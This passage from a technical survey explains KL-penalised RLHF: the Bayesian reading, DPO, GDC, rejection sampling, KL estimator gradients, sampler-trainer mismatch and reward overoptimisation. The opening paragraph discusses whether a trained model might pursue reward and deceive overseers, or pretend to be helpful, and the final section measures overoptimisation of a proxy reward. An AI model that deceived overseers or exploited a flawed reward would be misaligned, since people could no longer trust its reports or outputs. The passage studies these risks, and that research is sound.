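Hubinger and colleagues connect the Bayesian reading to safety. They ask whether a model after RLHF is still a predictor of text, now conditioned on the text receiving a high reward, or has become an agent that pursues reward and might deceive its overseers. They call the first possibility the "RLHF conditioning hypothesis" and consider it plausible but uncertain. The mathematics doesn't determine which is true, because the tilted distribution specifies only how often each response appears on the training prompts, and networks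 with different internal workings could produce the same frequencies.

Even if the hypothesis is true, the reward may not determine which condition the model has adopted. A reward for helpfulness fits both "this is a very helpful AI" and "this is an AI pretending to be helpful". Hubinger and colleagues also note that models trained with reinforcement learning often settle on one successful way of answering, whereas a model that matched the posterior would not. Korbak likewise distinguishes the claim about the optimum from the stronger claim about the models that training produces.

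### Conditioning on luck

The argument so far treats a response as a single choice. This is accurate enough when a model writes an answer, because each token it chooses is simply added to the text. When an agent uses tools or talks to people, the outcome also depends on how they respond, which is partly random. Conditioning on success then selects for good luck as well as good choices.

Suppose an agent has to book a flight. It can buy a seat now, for a reward of 2, or wait for a sale. Waiting earns 4 if the sale comes, which happens 20% of the time, and 0 if the seats sell out, so it earns 0.8 on average. The reference policy chooses each option half the time and earns 1.4 on average.

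At β = 1, the Bayesian update weights each option by its average of exp(r), which is e² = 7.4 for buying and 0.2 × e⁴ + 0.8 × e⁰ = 11.7 for waiting. The posterior probability of waiting is therefore 61%, and the posterior probability of a sale given waiting is 93%. An agent can choose to wait 61% of the time, but it can't make the sale more likely. Its average reward in the real world would then be 1.26, lower than before the update.

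Levine attributes the error to assuming that the agent can influence the environment a little. His correction keeps the environment's probabilities fixed and lets only the policy change. The average reward of each option then goes into the exponent, so waiting has weight e^0.8 = 2.2 and buying still has 7.4. The agent waits 23% of the time and earns 1.72. This policy also maximises expected reward minus the KL penalty on the agent's choices. So in random environments the reinforcement learning objective gives the sensible answer, and the Bayesian account agrees with it only when this restriction is added. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) calls the optimism an artifact of exact inference.

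With pass-or-fail rewards, the problem is milder. Russo (2026), in *Success Conditioning as Policy Improvement*, studies the common method of collecting attempts, keeping the successful ones and training the policy to imitate their actions. He proves that exact imitation never lowers the success rate, even when luck played a part in the successes. The improvement may be tiny, though. In his example, one option succeeds 49.5% of the time and the other 50.5%, and the starting policy chooses between them equally often. The better option accounts for 50.5% of the successes, so the new policy chooses it 50.5% of the time. The success rate rises from 50% to 50.005%, which is 1% of the possible gain.

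For a single choice, Russo's formula gives the relative improvement as the squared ratio of the standard deviation of the options' success rates to their mean. This equals the chi-squared divergence between the new policy and the old one, so a policy that has changed very little has improved very little. Designers can check this without running the new policy.

The flight example is consistent with his theorem, because the Bayesian update raises the average of exp(r), which corresponds to the success rate, from 9.6 to 10.0. The update lowers the average reward because exp(r) gives so much weight to the rare sale. Russo similarly warns that treating every score above some threshold as a success can produce larger improvements in the wrong quantity.

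*Making Sense of Reinforcement Learning and Probabilistic Inference*, by O'Donoghue, Osband and Ionescu, identifies a separate gap in the usual translation of reinforcement learning into inference. An agent that does not yet know how its environment works has to consider what it will learn from its actions, and the paper argues that the translation neglects this. The gap matters little for a single answer to a prompt, but much more for an agent that must explore.

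### Training on comparisons without a reward model

Distinguishing the target distribution from the method used to reach it also distinguishes two kinds of failure. Designers may choose a distribution that does not represent what people want, or they may choose a good one and approximate it badly. Once they have chosen the tilted distribution as the target, they can look for methods that need less computation to reach it.

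Direct preference optimisation (DPO), which Rafailov and colleagues introduced in 2023, needs no separate reward model and draws no samples from the policy during training. Its derivation reads the exact solution backwards. Taking logarithms of the formula for π* and solving for the reward gives

r(x, y) = β × log( π*(y | x) / π_ref(y | x) ) + β × log Z(x)

Any reward can therefore be written in terms of its own optimal policy. Z is still impossible to compute, but the Bradley-Terry model uses only the difference between two rewards for the same prompt. Subtracting makes β log Z(x) cancel:

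r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂) = β × log( π*(y₁ | x) / π_ref(y₁ | x) ) − β × log( π*(y₂ | x) / π_ref(y₂ | x) )

DPO puts the policy being trained, π, in place of π*. Call the resulting right-hand side m, with y₁ as the response that people chose and y₂ as the one they rejected. The formula then predicts that people choose y₁ with probability 1/(1 + exp(−m)), and training minimises

loss = −log( 1 / (1 + exp(−m)) )

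averaged over the comparisons. This is how designers fit a reward model, except that the network they adjust is the policy itself. *KL Penalty Control via Perturbation for Direct Preference Optimization* describes the change as turning policy optimisation into preference modelling.

In the example at β = 1, response B's reward is 1 higher than response A's, so people prefer B 73% of the time. With many comparisons in that proportion, the loss is lowest when B is 1.63 times as likely as A (0.30/0.50 × e). The tilted distribution has the same ratio.

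But if the data contain only comparisons of A with B, the loss depends only on that ratio. The tilted distribution gives A, B, C and D probabilities of 0.25, 0.40, 0.25 and 0.10. A policy that gives A 0.025, B 0.040 and D all the rest has the same loss, to rounding. Its KL divergence from the reference policy is 4.1 nats, compared with 0.24 for the tilted distribution, and 93% of the time it gives D, a response nobody has judged. DPO's derivation assumes a KL penalty over every possible response, but its loss constrains only the responses in the data. The loss can even fall while the chosen response becomes less likely, as long as the probability of the rejected one falls by a larger factor.

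Another problem arises when the data are so sparse that each pair was compared only once. The recorded preference is then unanimous, so the loss keeps falling as the gap between the two responses grows, and no positive value of β limits that gap. In practice, sharing parameters across prompts and stopping training after a few passes through the data both restrain the policy, but neither is the KL penalty in the derivation.

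*KL Penalty Control via Perturbation* adjusts β for each comparison instead of using one value for all of them. The method relies on another property of the exact solution. Raising the ratio π*/π_ref to the power λ and rescaling turns the solution for β into the solution for β/λ, so one trained policy and its reference are enough to estimate the effect of a slightly stronger or weaker penalty. For each pair, the method moves β in whichever direction would separate the chosen response from the rejected one more clearly. The resulting models scored higher on general chatbot benchmarks than models trained with most other versions of DPO.

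### Matching the target in the opposite direction

GDC defines a target distribution π* and then minimises KL(π* ‖ π), the opposite direction from the usual objective. This is equivalent to supervised training on samples from the target, but such samples are not readily available.

Since nobody does, the software samples from the policy and gives each response the weight

π_ref(y) × exp(r(y)/β) / π(y)

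At the start of training the policy equals the reference policy, so in the four-response example at β = 1 the weights are 2.7 for A, 7.4 for B and C, and 54.6 for D. Each update raises the probability of a sampled response in proportion to its weight. An occasional D therefore changes the policy much more than the other responses do, which makes training noisy.

Korbak and colleagues reduce the noise by subtracting the average weight from each weight, a technique from reinforcement learning. That average is Z, or 5.5 here, so A's weight becomes −2.8 and the update makes A less likely. With this change, GDC trained more stably on small batches and satisfied its constraints better. The method cannot be maximising the original weights, although they look like rewards, because their average is Z under every policy that gives some probability to all four responses.

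GDC can also impose requirements on the whole distribution, for example that half of a model's biographies should be about women. Korbak and colleagues point out that such a requirement cannot be expressed as a reward for single texts, since no single biography is balanced or unbalanced. Training on reward alone would move the share to 0 or 100%. But the target is still a tilted distribution. If 20% of the reference policy's biographies are about women, making each of them four times as likely relative to the others gives a share of 50%. Adding a bonus of β × log 4 for these biographies to the usual objective would give the same optimum. GDC's advantage is that designers specify the share they want and the method computes the bonus.

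### Sampling from the target without training

Designers can also reach the tilted distribution without changing the model. In rejection sampling, the software draws a response from the reference policy and keeps it with probability

exp( (r(y) − r_max)/β )

where r_max is the highest possible reward. If it rejects the response, it draws another. The responses it keeps follow the tilted distribution exactly.

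The chance of keeping a response equals its probability of O = 1 in the Bayesian reading, so in the four-response example the software accepts 10% of samples at β = 1. At β = 0.5 it accepts 2%, so each answer takes about 50 draws on average. The average number of draws rises further if designers don't know the highest reward and have to use a safe upper bound. With a bound of 6 instead of 4, the acceptance rate at β = 1 falls to 1.4%.

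Sampling this way usually takes too much compute for a product, but it is a good way to test a target before training on it. If D's high score is a mistake, designers who draw a hundred accepted samples at β = 0.5 will see D about 49 times. Since no training has happened yet, they will know the fault is in the target.

Long tasks make simple rejection wasteful, because the software finishes every attempt before discarding most of them. Hwang, Suri and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Monte Carlo*, drop weak attempts partway through. Their method is for agents built on commercial models that outsiders can query but cannot retrain. It has three steps:

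1. Run the agent on practice tasks and train a small separate model to predict, from a partly finished attempt, how much reward is still to come.
2. On a new task, run 15 attempts in parallel. At chosen points, replace them with 15 copies drawn at random from the current set, favouring those with better prospects, and let the copies continue separately.
3. Return the finished attempt with the highest reward.

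With perfect predictions and enough attempts, the weighted set at the end of the second step would approximate the tilted distribution. Returning the best attempt goes beyond that target, so the natural comparison is with best-of-15, which also returns the best attempt but never steers. Hwang and colleagues tested both on simulated online shopping (WebShop), science experiments (SciWorld) and crafting in the style of Minecraft (TextCraft):

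| Task | Model | One attempt | Best of 15 | Agentic Monte Carlo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebShop | Llama-3.2-11B | 0.159 | 0.562 | 0.625 |
| WebShop | GPT-4.1-mini | 0.113 | 0.403 | 0.488 |
| WebShop | GPT-5.1 | 0.171 | 0.519 | 0.543 |
| SciWorld | Llama-3.1-8B | 0.013 | 0.311 | 0.347 |
| SciWorld | GPT-4.1-mini | 0.250 | 0.616 | 0.673 |
| SciWorld | GPT-5.1 | 0.090 | 0.533 | 0.597 |
| TextCraft | Llama-3.2-11B | 0.102 | 0.296 | 0.543 |
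| TextCraft | GPT-4.1-mini | 0.432 | 0.728 | 0.852 |
| TextCraft | GPT-5.1 | 0.691 | 0.889 | 0.790 |

Most of the improvement over a single attempt comes from making 15 attempts and keeping the best. Steering adds a smaller improvement in most rows and makes the result worse in the last row. Hwang and colleagues suspect that GPT-5.1's attempts at TextCraft were too short and too similar to teach the small model much, so the small model sometimes discarded good attempts.

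They also compared steering with GRPO, a widely used reinforcement learning algorithm, using published GRPO scores for SciWorld. With the same 3-billion-parameter Qwen model, steering did better once it used 25 attempts per task. With GPT-5.1 as the agent, five attempts were enough to beat a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model trained with GRPO, though much of that advantage comes from GPT-5.1 being the stronger model. GRPO does its heavy computation once, during training, while steering needs many attempts at every new task.

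Hwang and colleagues treat the environment's responses as part of the prior, so their posterior gives more weight to attempts in which those responses happened to be favourable. This is harmless in a simulator, because the software has carried out the lucky attempt and can return it. But an agent spending a customer's money in a real shop cannot place fifteen orders and keep only the best one.

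## How the penalty is computed and enforced during training

Most designers approximate the tilted distribution through training. They adjust the policy's weights in many small steps, each meant to raise the expected reward minus the penalty. The software estimates both terms from a few hundred sampled responses. The reward term is simple to estimate, but the penalty is harder, and several widely used training libraries have computed its gradient incorrectly.

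### One training step

Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking KL Regularization in RLHF*, set out the usual procedure:

1. The software draws a batch of prompts and samples several responses to each from the current policy. In their own experiments it drew 32 prompts and sampled eight responses to each, 256 in all.
2. A reward model or a checking program scores every response.
3. The policy and the frozen reference policy each process the finished responses once. The software records the log probability that each model gives every token, and the differences add up to the response's log ratio, log(π/π_ref).
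4. The software computes a gradient from these numbers and changes the policy's weights.

In the four-response example, suppose β = 1 and the policy gives A, B, C and D probabilities of 0.20, 0.40, 0.30 and 0.10. Each response's penalised reward is its reward minus β times the log ratio. Its advantage is that penalised reward minus the policy's average of 1.70, and this determines whether the update makes the response more or less likely.

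| Response | Reward | Log ratio | Penalised reward | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | −0.92 | 1.92 | 0.22 |
| B | 2 | 0.29 | 1.71 | 0.01 |
| C | 2 | 0.46 | 1.54 | −0.16 |
| D | 4 | 2.30 | 1.70 | 0.00 |

The update makes A more likely and C less likely, although A has the lowest reward. Earlier training lowered A's probability too far, and the penalty partly reverses this. In the exact solution for β = 1, A and C each have a probability of 0.25. All four penalised rewards then equal 1.71, so every advantage is zero and the average update is zero.

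### The policy gradient

The gradient in step 4 comes from a short derivation. Write θ for the policy's weights and ∇ for the derivative with respect to them. For one prompt, the expected reward is Σ π(y) × r(y), and only π depends on θ:

∇J = Σ r(y) × ∇π(y)

The derivative of a logarithm gives ∇π(y) = π(y) × ∇log π(y), and substituting this turns the sum into an average over the policy's own samples, which the software can estimate:

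∇J = E[ r(y) × ∇log π(y) ]

The score function, ∇log π(y), is the direction of change in the weights that raises the probability of y fastest. The software multiplies it by the reward and averages over the batch. It doesn't need to differentiate the reward, so the reward can come from a program that runs unit tests or from a neural network.

The score function averages to zero, because Σ ∇π(y) is the derivative of a sum that always equals 1. Subtracting the same number from every reward therefore leaves the average gradient unchanged, and a well-chosen number makes the gradient estimate much less noisy. GRPO subtracts the mean reward of the responses to the same prompt, then divides by the standard deviation of those rewards.

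Differentiating the KL divergence in the same way gives two terms, E[ log(π/π_ref) × ∇log π ] and E[ ∇log π ]. The second is zero, so the gradient of the full objective is

∇J_β = E[ (r − β × log(π/π_ref)) × ∇log π ]

This justifies subtracting the penalty from the reward, as Ziegler and colleagues did, and treating the result as a fixed number. Programmers call this detaching the number, which means the software does not differentiate it.

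GRPO, which DeepSeek introduced for mathematical reasoning, adds an estimate of the divergence to the loss (the quantity that the software minimises) rather than to the reward. The software then differentiates the estimate directly.

Where the penalty is applied affects what β means. PPO-style software usually subtracts the penalty from the reward and then rescales the result, so both scale together. GRPO rescales only the reward, dividing it by the standard deviation of the rewards for that prompt. If half the responses pass a yes-or-no check, the standard deviation is 0.5, so the division doubles the reward and halves the penalty's relative strength. If one response in eight passes, the penalty is about a third as strong. If all eight pass or all fail, every advantage is zero and only the penalty affects the policy on that prompt.

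### Three estimates of the same divergence

Software that adds the penalty to the loss needs a formula for each sample. Three are common. With s = π_ref/π, they are

k1 = −log s

k2 = (log s)² / 2

k3 = s − 1 − log s

k1 is the log ratio from the definition of KL divergence. John Schulman popularised k3 in a 2020 blog post as a less noisy alternative. Suppose that there are two possible responses, and that the policy gives each a probability of 0.5 while the reference policy gives them 0.25 and 0.75. The true KL divergence is 0.5 × log 2 + 0.5 × log(2/3), or 0.144 nats.

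| | s | k1 | k2 | k3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First response | 0.5 | 0.693 | 0.240 | 0.193 |
| Second response | 1.5 | −0.405 | 0.082 | 0.095 |
| Average over the policy's samples | 1 | 0.144 | 0.161 | 0.144 |

k1 and k3 are unbiased, meaning that they average to the true divergence, while k2 comes out too high here. k3 works because s − 1 averages to zero over the policy's samples, so adding it to k1 changes individual values but not the mean. It also makes every value zero or positive. In this case k1 needs about 120 times as many samples as k3 for an equally precise estimate.

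Liu and colleagues point out that k3 loses this advantage when the two models are far apart. If the policy almost never gives a response that the reference policy often gives, s is very large when that response does appear, and the variance of k3 can be infinite.

### The right value with the wrong gradient

Training doesn't use the value of the penalty, however. It uses the gradient, and a good estimator of one can be a bad estimator of the other. For any estimator k, the derivative of its average has two parts:

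∇E[k] = E[∇k] + E[ k × ∇log π ]

The gradient of the expected value of k, the per-sample estimate of the KL penalty, has two parts. The first is the change in k on a given sample, and the second arises because changing the weights also changes which samples the policy produces. Differentiating k as a loss gives only the first part, because the software treats the samples as fixed, while subtracting k from the reward gives only the second. *A Comedy of Estimators* (2025) uses this split to check the common combinations of estimator and placement in the loss or reward.

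Using k1 as a loss has no effect on average. The reference policy's log probability is a constant, so its gradient is zero. This leaves only the score function, which averages to zero. The penalty looks correct on a training chart but only adds noise to the updates.

When used as a loss, k2 has the derivative log(π/π_ref) × ∇log π, which is the correct gradient. It is the only one of the three estimators that works as a loss, even though its average value is wrong.

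When k3 is used as a loss, its derivative is (1 − s) × ∇log π. The average of this derivative is the gradient of KL(π_ref ‖ π), whereas the objective uses KL(π ‖ π_ref).

In the two-response case, a single number, the difference between the two logits, controls the policy. The correct derivative of the KL divergence with respect to that number is 0.275. The combinations give:

| Estimator | Subtracted from the reward | Added to the loss |
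|---|---|---|
| k1 | 0.275 | 0 |
| k2 | 0.040 | 0.275 |
| k3 | 0.025 | 0.250 |

k3 as a loss is nearly right here because the two models are close. Now suppose the policy gives half its probability to a response that the reference policy gives one time in a million. The correct derivative is 3.45, but k3 as a loss gives 0.50, about a seventh of that.

If the policy gives that response 99% of the time, the factor that multiplies the score function should be 13.8 for the favoured response and −4.6 for the other one. With k3, the factors are about 1 and −99. Nearly all of the correction then depends on the other response, which makes up only one sample in a hundred. In a group of eight samples, it is absent 92% of the time, and when it does appear, the update is very large.

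k3 in the reward can be worse than useless. Suppose the policy gives a response 10% of the time and the reference policy gives it 50% of the time. k3 is 2.39 for that response and 0.14 for the alternative. Subtracting these numbers from the reward punishes the response for having become rare, which makes it rarer still. The penalty then pushes the policy away from the reference policy. k1 avoids this because it is negative for responses that have become too rare, so subtracting it rewards them.

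### What happened in training runs

Liu and colleagues tested k1 as a loss on a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model, with about 7,300 mathematics prompts and a strong penalty of β = 0.5. They used each batch for only one update, so the samples always came from the current model. The training curves were almost the same as without any penalty, as expected from the zero gradient.

In *A Comedy of Estimators*, the added noise destabilized training. The researchers trained Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on the 7,500 training questions of MATH, a collection of competition problems, with β at 0.05, 0.1, 0.3 and 1. With k1 as a loss, Qwen became unstable at the two largest values and Llama at every value except 0.1. When they made four updates from each batch, Qwen collapsed in every run. With k3 in the reward, both models collapsed partly or completely at every β.

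k3 as a loss, GRPO's choice, trained stably, but the models did worse than with k1 in the reward. At β = 0.05, k1 in the reward gave Qwen scores that were 6% higher on average, in relative terms, on mathematics and 19% higher on college physics, chemistry and biology. For Llama the gains were 16% on mathematics and 4% on the sciences.

Part of this gap may come from the strength of the penalty, because the same β restrains the policy by different amounts under the two methods, and scores fell under both as β rose. Another test makes the gradient a more convincing explanation. The experimenters restored the full gradient by putting the estimator in both the reward and the loss, once with k1 and once with k3. At β = 0.1, both versions did better than k3 in the loss alone, and so did k1 in the reward alone. They also measured entropy and divergence from the base model during training, but neither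 explained the differences in score.

The evidence for k2 is more limited. Liu and colleagues found that k2 as a loss kept the policy closer to the reference policy than k3 did, with steadier rewards and response lengths. *Principled RL for Diffusion LLMs Emerges from a Sequence-Level Perspective* (2025) reports a larger difference in diffusion language models, which don't write strictly from left to right. With k1 as a loss, the estimated divergence fell far below zero, although a true KL divergence is never negative. Gradients spiked with k3, while training was stable with k2. *Future-KL Regularized GRPO* uses k3 for the reported value and k2 for the gradient.

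The proof for k2 also assumes that the software squares the log ratio of the whole response. Software often applies the formula to each token separately, which omits part of the gradient. In the earlier example about two medicines, the policy began with "Yes" as often as the reference policy did, but the two were 2.76 nats apart on the next token after "Yes". A token-level k2 loss has no gradient on the first token's probabilities, because they already match. Putting k1 in the reward penalises a response that starts with "Yes" for the divergence that follows, so the policy also learns to say "Yes" less often. The token-level version therefore minimises something slightly different from the KL divergence over whole responses.

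### Reusing old samples

Sampling takes so much computation that designers often make several updates from one batch. Ziegler and colleagues made four. After the first update, the samples no longer come from the current policy, so the software has to reweight them. It multiplies each term by the importance weight

w = π / π_old

where π_old is the policy that produced the batch. If a token's probability has risen from 0.5 to 0.6, its weight is 1.2.

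Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025) point out in *On the Design of KL-Regularized Policy Gradient Algorithms for LLM Reasoning* that GRPO applies this weight to the reward term but not to the penalty. They propose multiplying k3 by w as well. The average of w × k3 over old samples equals the average of k3 over the current policy, which is the KL divergence at that token. This holds for any values of the current model's parameters, so differentiating the whole product gives the right gradient, given the text so far. The method also works on fresh samples, where w equals 1 but its derivative is the score function, which supplies the part of the gradient that differentiating k3 alone leaves out.

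Zhang and colleagues call their family of methods regularised policy gradient (RPG) and tested it with a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model on problems from AIME, an American mathematics competition. They compared it with GRPO and with DAPO, a later variant that drops the KL penalty. After 400 training steps, the accuracies were:

| Method | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 34.6% | 29.0% |
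| DAPO | 40.6% | 35.1% |
| Best RPG version | 44.6% | 41.3% |

RPG's lead over DAPO is smaller if each method is judged by its best score during training, at 45.3% against 44.8% on the 2024 problems and 43.1% against 39.4% on the 2025 problems. The result also doesn't isolate the effect of the missing weight, because RPG differs from GRPO in selecting prompts by difficulty, limiting large weights differently and penalising overlong answers.

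Zhang and colleagues regularly replaced the reference policy with a copy of the current policy, so their penalty limited how far the policy moved after each replacement rather than its total distance from the starting model.

### The reference policy and the previous policy

Training software often compares the policy with two earlier models, and it is easy to confuse them. The KL penalty refers to the frozen reference policy. PPO's clipping refers to π_old, the policy that produced the latest batch. For each token with advantage A, PPO maximises

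min( w × A, clip(w, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) × A )

where clip replaces a weight outside the range with the nearest limit. Suppose ε = 0.2 and a token with a positive advantage had probability 0.30 when the software sampled it. Once its probability reaches 0.36, raising it further doesn't improve the objective, so that token stops contributing to the update. If the advantage is negative, the same happens at 0.24. Updates for other tokens can still carry the probability past these limits, because all tokens share the same weights.

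Clipping keeps the policy close enough to π_old for the old samples to remain informative. It doesn't limit the total movement over training, because each batch uses a new π_old. A token that starts at a probability of 0.01 and rises by 20% with each batch reaches 0.95 after 25 batches. Its log ratio to the frozen reference policy is then 4.6, and the KL penalty applies to the full amount every time the token appears.

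*Unifying Stable Optimization and Reference Regularization in RLHF* argues that the two restrictions increasingly conflict. The policy has to stay near both models, and as they move apart, fewer policies satisfy both conditions. The paper replaces them with one penalty:

β × ( α × KL(π ‖ π_ref) + (1 − α) × KL(π ‖ π_old) )

Penalizing KL divergence from the reference policy with weight α and from the previous policy with weight 1−α is equivalent to a single KL penalty measured from a blend of the two, with probabilities proportional to π_ref^α × π_old^(1−α). For example, if the reference policy gives two responses probabilities of 0.25 and 0.75, the previous policy gives each 0.5, and α = 0.1, the blend gives them 0.47 and 0.53.

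On a dataset of helpful dialogues, a Qwen2-7B model trained with standard PPO beat its starting model in 80.9% of comparisons judged by a larger Qwen model. Replacing the fixed penalty with the blended one raised this to 88.4%, and adding clipping raised it to 90.4%. The paper's main method, DAR, turns the objective into supervised training on sampled responses, giving more weight to those that have a high advantage and haven't become much more likely than under the reference policy. Averaged over summarisation, helpfulness and harmlessness, DAR beat the starting model in 92.4% of comparisons judged by GPT-4-Turbo, compared with 85.2% for GRPO.

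These are good results, but the explanation may be simpler than a conflict between two restrictions. Suppose that the rewards are fixed and each update reaches its optimum. The new policy is then proportional to

π_ref^α × π_old^(1−α) × exp(r/β)

Training stops when the new policy equals the old one. Solving for that policy gives

π ∝ π_ref × exp( r/(αβ) )

This is the usual tilted distribution with a penalty coefficient of αβ. With α = 0.1 and β = 0.05, the long-run coefficient for leaving the reference policy is only 0.005, so the policy can eventually move much further from the reference while each step stays small. The paper compares reward at equal divergence, but for DAR it measures divergence from the two models combined, not from the reference policy alone, so the comparison doesn't show how far the policy moves from the reference.

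The fixed reference still matters. Setting α to 0 left only the penalty for moving away from the previous policy, and responses became needlessly long, with 8% never reaching an end marker. Small steps kept training stable but did not stop the policy from exploiting the reward.

### Adjusting β during training

Ziegler and colleagues held the divergence near its target with a simple controller. After each batch, it computes how far the measured divergence is from the target, as a fraction of the target, and limits the result to between −0.2 and 0.2:

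e = clip( (KL − target)/target, −0.2, 0.2 )

new β = old β × (1 + 0.1 × e)

Suppose the target is 10 nats, the measured divergence is 13 and β is 0.100. The relative error is 0.3, which the controller caps at 0.2, so β rises by 2% to 0.102. If the measured divergence is instead 9 nats, the relative error is −0.1 and β falls by 1% to 0.099.

The limit stops one noisy batch from changing the penalty much, but it also makes the controller slow. β can change by at most 2% per batch, so it takes about 35 batches to double. That is fast enough for a run of nearly 2,000 batches, like the one on the style tasks, but the policy can overshoot the target for a while. At the start of training the divergence is zero, so β falls by the full 2% per batch until the policy approaches the target. The controller therefore serves to reach an average divergence by the end of training, and a designer who needs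 a strict limit at every step has to add one.

### When the sampler and the trainer disagree

The derivations so far assume that the software has the probabilities with which it sampled each token. In practice, designers generate text with a fast program such as vLLM and compute gradients with another, such as FSDP or Megatron. Both programs load the same weights, but they assign slightly different probabilities to the same token.

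The differences begin with rounding. Computers store numbers with limited precision, so adding the same numbers in a different order can change the result, and the two programs add them in different orders. The order can also depend on how many responses a program processes at once. The effect is larger in mixture-of-experts models, which send each token through only a few of their many subnetworks. A small rounding difference can change which subnetworks process a token, and that change affects every later layer.

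*Diagnosing Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning via a Zero-Mismatch Reference* (2026) gives an example of this mismatch from a Qwen3-8B model solving a competition problem. The sampler continued "The problem states" with "that", while the trainer's most probable continuation was a colon and a line break, at 56%. The sampler and trainer differ far less on most tokens, but in one training run the largest gap in each batch was often close to 1 in log probability, which is a factor of about 2.7 in probability.

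To isolate the effect, the experimenters built VeXact, a slower sampler whose probabilities match the trainer's exactly. They trained a 30-billion-parameter mixture-of-experts model once with vLLM and once with VeXact, and changed nothing else. With vLLM, the training reward began to fall after step 280, dropping from 0.57 to 0.26, and the score on held-out competition problems fell from 0.29 to 0.07. With VeXact, the reward rose to 0.75 and the held-out score to 0.53. This is strong evidence that a numerical mismatch between the sampler and the trainer can by itself make training fail.

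A second experiment used GRPO on a 1.7-billion-parameter model. With VeXact, the reward stayed near 0.93. When the experiment used vLLM and the trainer recomputed the old probabilities, the reward fell to about 0.40 over the first 650 steps and eventually to almost zero. Estimates of the KL divergence between the current and previous policies stayed nearly flat during the early decline, so monitoring them would not have revealed the problem. Using the sampler's recorded probabilities instead avoided the final collapse, but the reward still fell to about 0.4.

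The mismatch also distorts the penalty for leaving the reference policy. Call the sampler's distribution q and the trainer's π. Software that averages the trainer's log ratios over the sampler's responses gets

E_q[ log(π/π_ref) ] = KL(q ‖ π_ref) − KL(q ‖ π)

The trainer therefore understates the distance between the reference policy and the model that generates the text. The same happens if a designer sets a temperature in the sampler but not in the trainer. In the four-response example, suppose each response is a single token and the policy with probabilities 0.20, 0.40, 0.30 and 0.10 is sampled at τ = 0.5. The trainer reports 0.25 nats, but the sampling distribution is 0.31 nats from the reference policy.

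One remedy for this mismatch is to reweight each token by the trainer's probability divided by the sampler's. *QaRL* (2026) and Yu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning*, both keep this ratio separate from PPO's weight, which corrects for updates to the policy. Using the exact ratio is right on average, but it gives a few tokens such large weights that they dominate the batch. Yu and colleagues measured the mismatch in a trained mixture-of-experts model and calculated that the bound on the gradient's error was more than twenty times as large with the exact correction as with no correction.

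Designers therefore usually cap the ratio or discard the worst tokens. Yu and colleagues show that a fixed cap acts mostly on tokens the model was unsure about. If p is the trainer's probability for a token and the trainer's odds are d times the sampler's, the mismatch ratio is

p + (1 − p) × d

When the odds differ by a factor of 2, the ratio is 1.9 for a token with p = 0.1 but only 1.01 for one with p = 0.99. In their measurements, the size of d hardly depended on p, so they cap d, which tightens the limit on the ratio as p rises. Across three mixture-of-experts models, this correction had the highest average score on five mathematics benchmarks among those they tested.

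Other designers reduce the disagreement between the sampler and the trainer. Some run both programs in a more precise number format, and some record which subnetworks the sampler chose and make the trainer use the same ones. These methods also correct the text that comes before each token, whereas reweighting one token at a time adjusts only the choice of that token and leaves any small bias the sampler introduced into the preceding text.

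## How much true quality a KL budget buys

A KL budget limits how far the policy moves from the reference policy, but it doesn't say how much better the responses become. In the four-response example, suppose again that the proxy reward is right about A, B and C but wrong about D, so that the true rewards are 1, 2, 2 and 0. The tilted distribution then gives these results:

| β | KL (nats) | Proxy reward | True reward |
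|---|---|---|---|
| Very large | 0 | 1.52 | 1.48 |
| 2 | 0.05 | 1.70 | 1.56 |
| 1.36 | 0.11 | 1.80 | 1.58 |
| 1 | 0.24 | 1.95 | 1.56 |
| 0.5 | 1.76 | 2.93 | 0.95 |

The true reward peaks at 0.11 nats, and by 0.47 nats the policy is no better than the reference policy, although the proxy reward is still rising. Researchers use the term overoptimisation for the stage after the peak.

*Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues, 2026) derives how an error in the proxy changes the exact solution. Compared with a policy tilted by the true reward, each response's probability is multiplied by an extra factor of exp(error/β) before rescaling. D's error is 4, so its factor is about 55 at β = 1 and about 3,000 at β = 0.5. Halving β can therefore turn a small mistake in the policy into a large one.

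### Measuring the peak

In *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues measured overoptimisation with human judges. They trained models to summarise Reddit posts, optimising the same reward model to different degrees. As optimisation increased, people liked the summaries more at first and then less.

Fitting a curve takes far more human judgments than finding a peak, so Gao, Schulman and Hilton replaced the human judges with a gold reward model, the 6-billion-parameter one from InstructGPT. The gold model scored both responses in 100,000 pairs, and the higher-scoring one was labelled as preferred. They trained proxy reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters on 90,000 of these labels, then optimised a 1.2-billion-parameter policy against each proxy and scored the results with the gold model. They shifted and scaled the gold scores so that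 the starting policy averaged 0 and the variance was 1.

With d standing for the square root of the KL divergence, two formulas fitted the gold scores:

best-of-n: R = d × (a − b × d)

reinforcement learning: R = d × (a − b × log d)

The constants a and b differ between the two methods and depend on the proxy. In the paper they are α and β, but that β is unrelated to the penalty coefficient. Roughly, a determines how fast the true reward rises, and b determines how strongly the curve bends down.

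Setting the derivative to zero gives the peak of each curve. Best-of-n peaks at d = a/(2b), with a gain of a²/(4b). Reinforcement learning peaks at d = exp(a/b − 1), with a gain of b × exp(a/b − 1). For example, if a = 0.8 and b = 0.2 for best-of-n, the peak is at d = 2, a KL divergence of 4 nats, which takes about 150 samples per prompt. The gain is 0.8 at the peak and falls to zero at 16 nats. The gain always falls to zero at four times the peak's KL divergence for best-of-n, and at about 7.4 times for reinforcement learning.

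Gao and colleagues chose the formula for best-of-n using data up to n = 1,000, or 6 nats, and it then successfully predicted the scores up to n = 60,000, or 10 nats. The formula for reinforcement learning can't be right near the start of training, because its slope is infinite at d = 0.

Larger proxies had smaller values of b, so the true reward peaked at a larger KL divergence and reached a higher value. For reinforcement learning, the coefficient a hardly depended on the proxy's size. More comparisons also helped, although Gao and colleagues found no simple formula for the effect. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, reward models of every size were barely better than chance. Collecting four times as many comparisons made a difference, but training on the same ones four times didn't.

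The gold score peaked at almost the same KL divergence for a 6-billion-parameter policy as for a 1.2-billion-parameter one, although the larger policy gained less because it started out better. With only two sizes tested, this is thin evidence, but it suggests that a suitable budget depends more on the reward model than on the policy.

### Why the true reward falls

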